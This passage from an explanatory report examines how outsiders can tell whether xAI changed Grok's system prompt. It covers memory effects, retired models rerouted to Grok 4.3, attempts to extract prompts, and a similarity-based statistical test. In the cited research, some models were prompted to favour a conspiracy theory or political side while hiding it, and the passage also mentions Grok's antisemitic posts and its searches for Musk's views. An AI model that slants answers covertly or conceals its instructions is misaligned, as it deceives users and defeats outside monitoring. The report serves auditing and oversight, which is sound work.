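Consumer chatbots may also remember earlier conversations, which a single API request does not include. The Algorithms+Elections Project measured the effect of memory in ChatGPT by having people ask the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. xAI has also added memory to Grok. If its effect is as small as in ChatGPT, it cannot explain a large shift, but it could make Grok answer two users slightly differently on the same day.

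### Retired models and missing prompts

From July 2025 to May 2026, both Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 were available through the API, so a tester could have run each with the May and July prompts to get all four scores. None of the comparisons did this, and testers no longer can, because xAI now sends requests for both models to Grok 4.3, with reasoning effort set to none for Grok 3 requests and low for Grok 4 requests. xAI does this even though the original Grok 4 had a dated name, grok-4-0709, and it tells developers that a dated name always refers to one release.

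Anyone who tried to compare Grok 3 with Grok 4 today would be comparing Grok 4.3 with itself at two reasoning settings. They could easily mistake the effect of the reasoning setting for a difference between the two older models.

Missing prompts cause a similar problem. xAI never published the altered prompt behind the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, so *Don't Change My View* could not include it in its test. There are also no known Times results from the period when the prompt contained the 13 July note about Musk's views, only from before and after it. Even a complete set of prompts would need a record of when each one went live and which product used it.

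Asking Grok for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn its prompt. Willison describes an attempt to get the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan. The chatbot appeared to refuse, although this may have been a display fault. Another user obtained a prompt, but Grok may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search and repeated it.

### Detecting a changed prompt from the answers

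An outsider who cannot see the prompt may still be able to detect that it has changed. *Don't Change My View*, by Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, adapts a test that Levin and colleagues originally designed to find out whether someone else's chatbot was running on a copied system prompt.

The test compares the average meaning of the answers from before and after the suspected change. If a and b are the lists of numbers that represent the two averages, their similarity is

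similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. A similarity of 1 means that the two averages point in exactly the same direction. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the answers between the two groups in which the similarity is as low as the real one, or lower. If this happens in 12 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.012, and the test reports a change because that is below 0.05.

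The test made no errors on Grok 4, but every comparison with a changed prompt used the same heavily altered version. The researchers rewrote several instructions, telling Grok, for example, to favor "Judeo-Christian ethics" and to judge media sources against "biblical values". The result doesn't show that the test would detect an edit of one or two lines, like those xAI made in July.

Tests on other models give better evidence that the method can detect subtle steering. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 prompts that described the model as sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or a political controversy but told it not to say so, then asked general political questions. The test detected all 62 altered prompts for each GPT model and 61 of 62 for Claude.

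The test assumes that the model stays the same, so a tester can attribute a change to the prompt only after ruling out a new model. In a live product, different search results could also trigger the test. Even if nothing changed, a tester who ran it every week for a year at the 0.05 level would expect two or three false alarms, and would have about a 93 percent chance of at least one.

A tester could send xAI's published prompt to the same model through the API, with the same tools, and compare the answers with those of the live chatbot. A difference beyond chance would suggest that xAI was using something it had not published. This comparison might have given an early warning on 8 July 2025, when the public files lacked a line that xAI later blamed for Grok's behavior. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a hidden instruction might affect only subjects that the tester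 didn't ask about.

### What would allow attribution

| Comparison | What differed | What the result can be attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Times, prompts by date | The prompt, and possibly the model | The prompt, if the reporters used one model |
| Times, public and business versions | Whether Grok had the public prompt | The prompt as a whole, if the model was the same |
| Brookings | Model, prompt, search and quiz wording | The product as a whole, or the wording |
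| Timoneda | The model, and possibly reasoning or hidden text | The newer release as the API served it |
| Convovo, with and without search | Search and the details of the candidates | The two together |
| *Don't Change My View* | The prompt | The prompt |

A test could separate the causes by running two fixed models with two complete prompts, and each combination with search on and off, for a total of eight versions of Grok. Asking each version the Times's 41 questions 20 times would produce 6,560 replies. Promptfoo paid about $280 for 10,000 short replies, so even with search fees, cost would be a smaller obstacle than getting access to the old models and an accurate record of the prompts, both of which only xAI can provide.

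Outsiders can collect the answers themselves, but they have to do it at the time because, as Metaxa and Engler point out, no one can later find out how a chatbot would have answered a question nobody asked it. Weekly monitoring like theirs avoids that problem, but for Grok an archive would also need to include the pages and posts used for each answer, so that testers could later give them to another model.

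### Cause and intent

Even a complete experiment could show only what caused a change, not whether xAI wanted it. A company can also try to change an answer and fail.

Musk's public complaints are useful evidence because they came before the changes and were about particular answers. "Will fix in the morning" is direct evidence that he wanted a different answer about threats to Western civilization. His complaint about Grok "parroting legacy media" gives a likely motive for the later instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased. Neither statement proves which edit changed the answer or shows that he wanted the other shifts the Times measured, such as those on the economy.

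xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect a week after withdrawing it. xAI may not have foreseen the line's effects when it first added it, but by the time it restored the line, it had seen how Grok behaved with it, although it mainly blamed other instructions for the antisemitic posts. Restoring the line is therefore better evidence than first adding it that xAI wanted, or at least accepted, its usual effects.

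Grok's searches for Musk's opinions look less deliberate, even though they could bring its answers closer to his. Willison thought there was a good chance they were unintended. xAI had an obvious reason to disavow them, as it did within days, but it also changed the prompt to discourage them.
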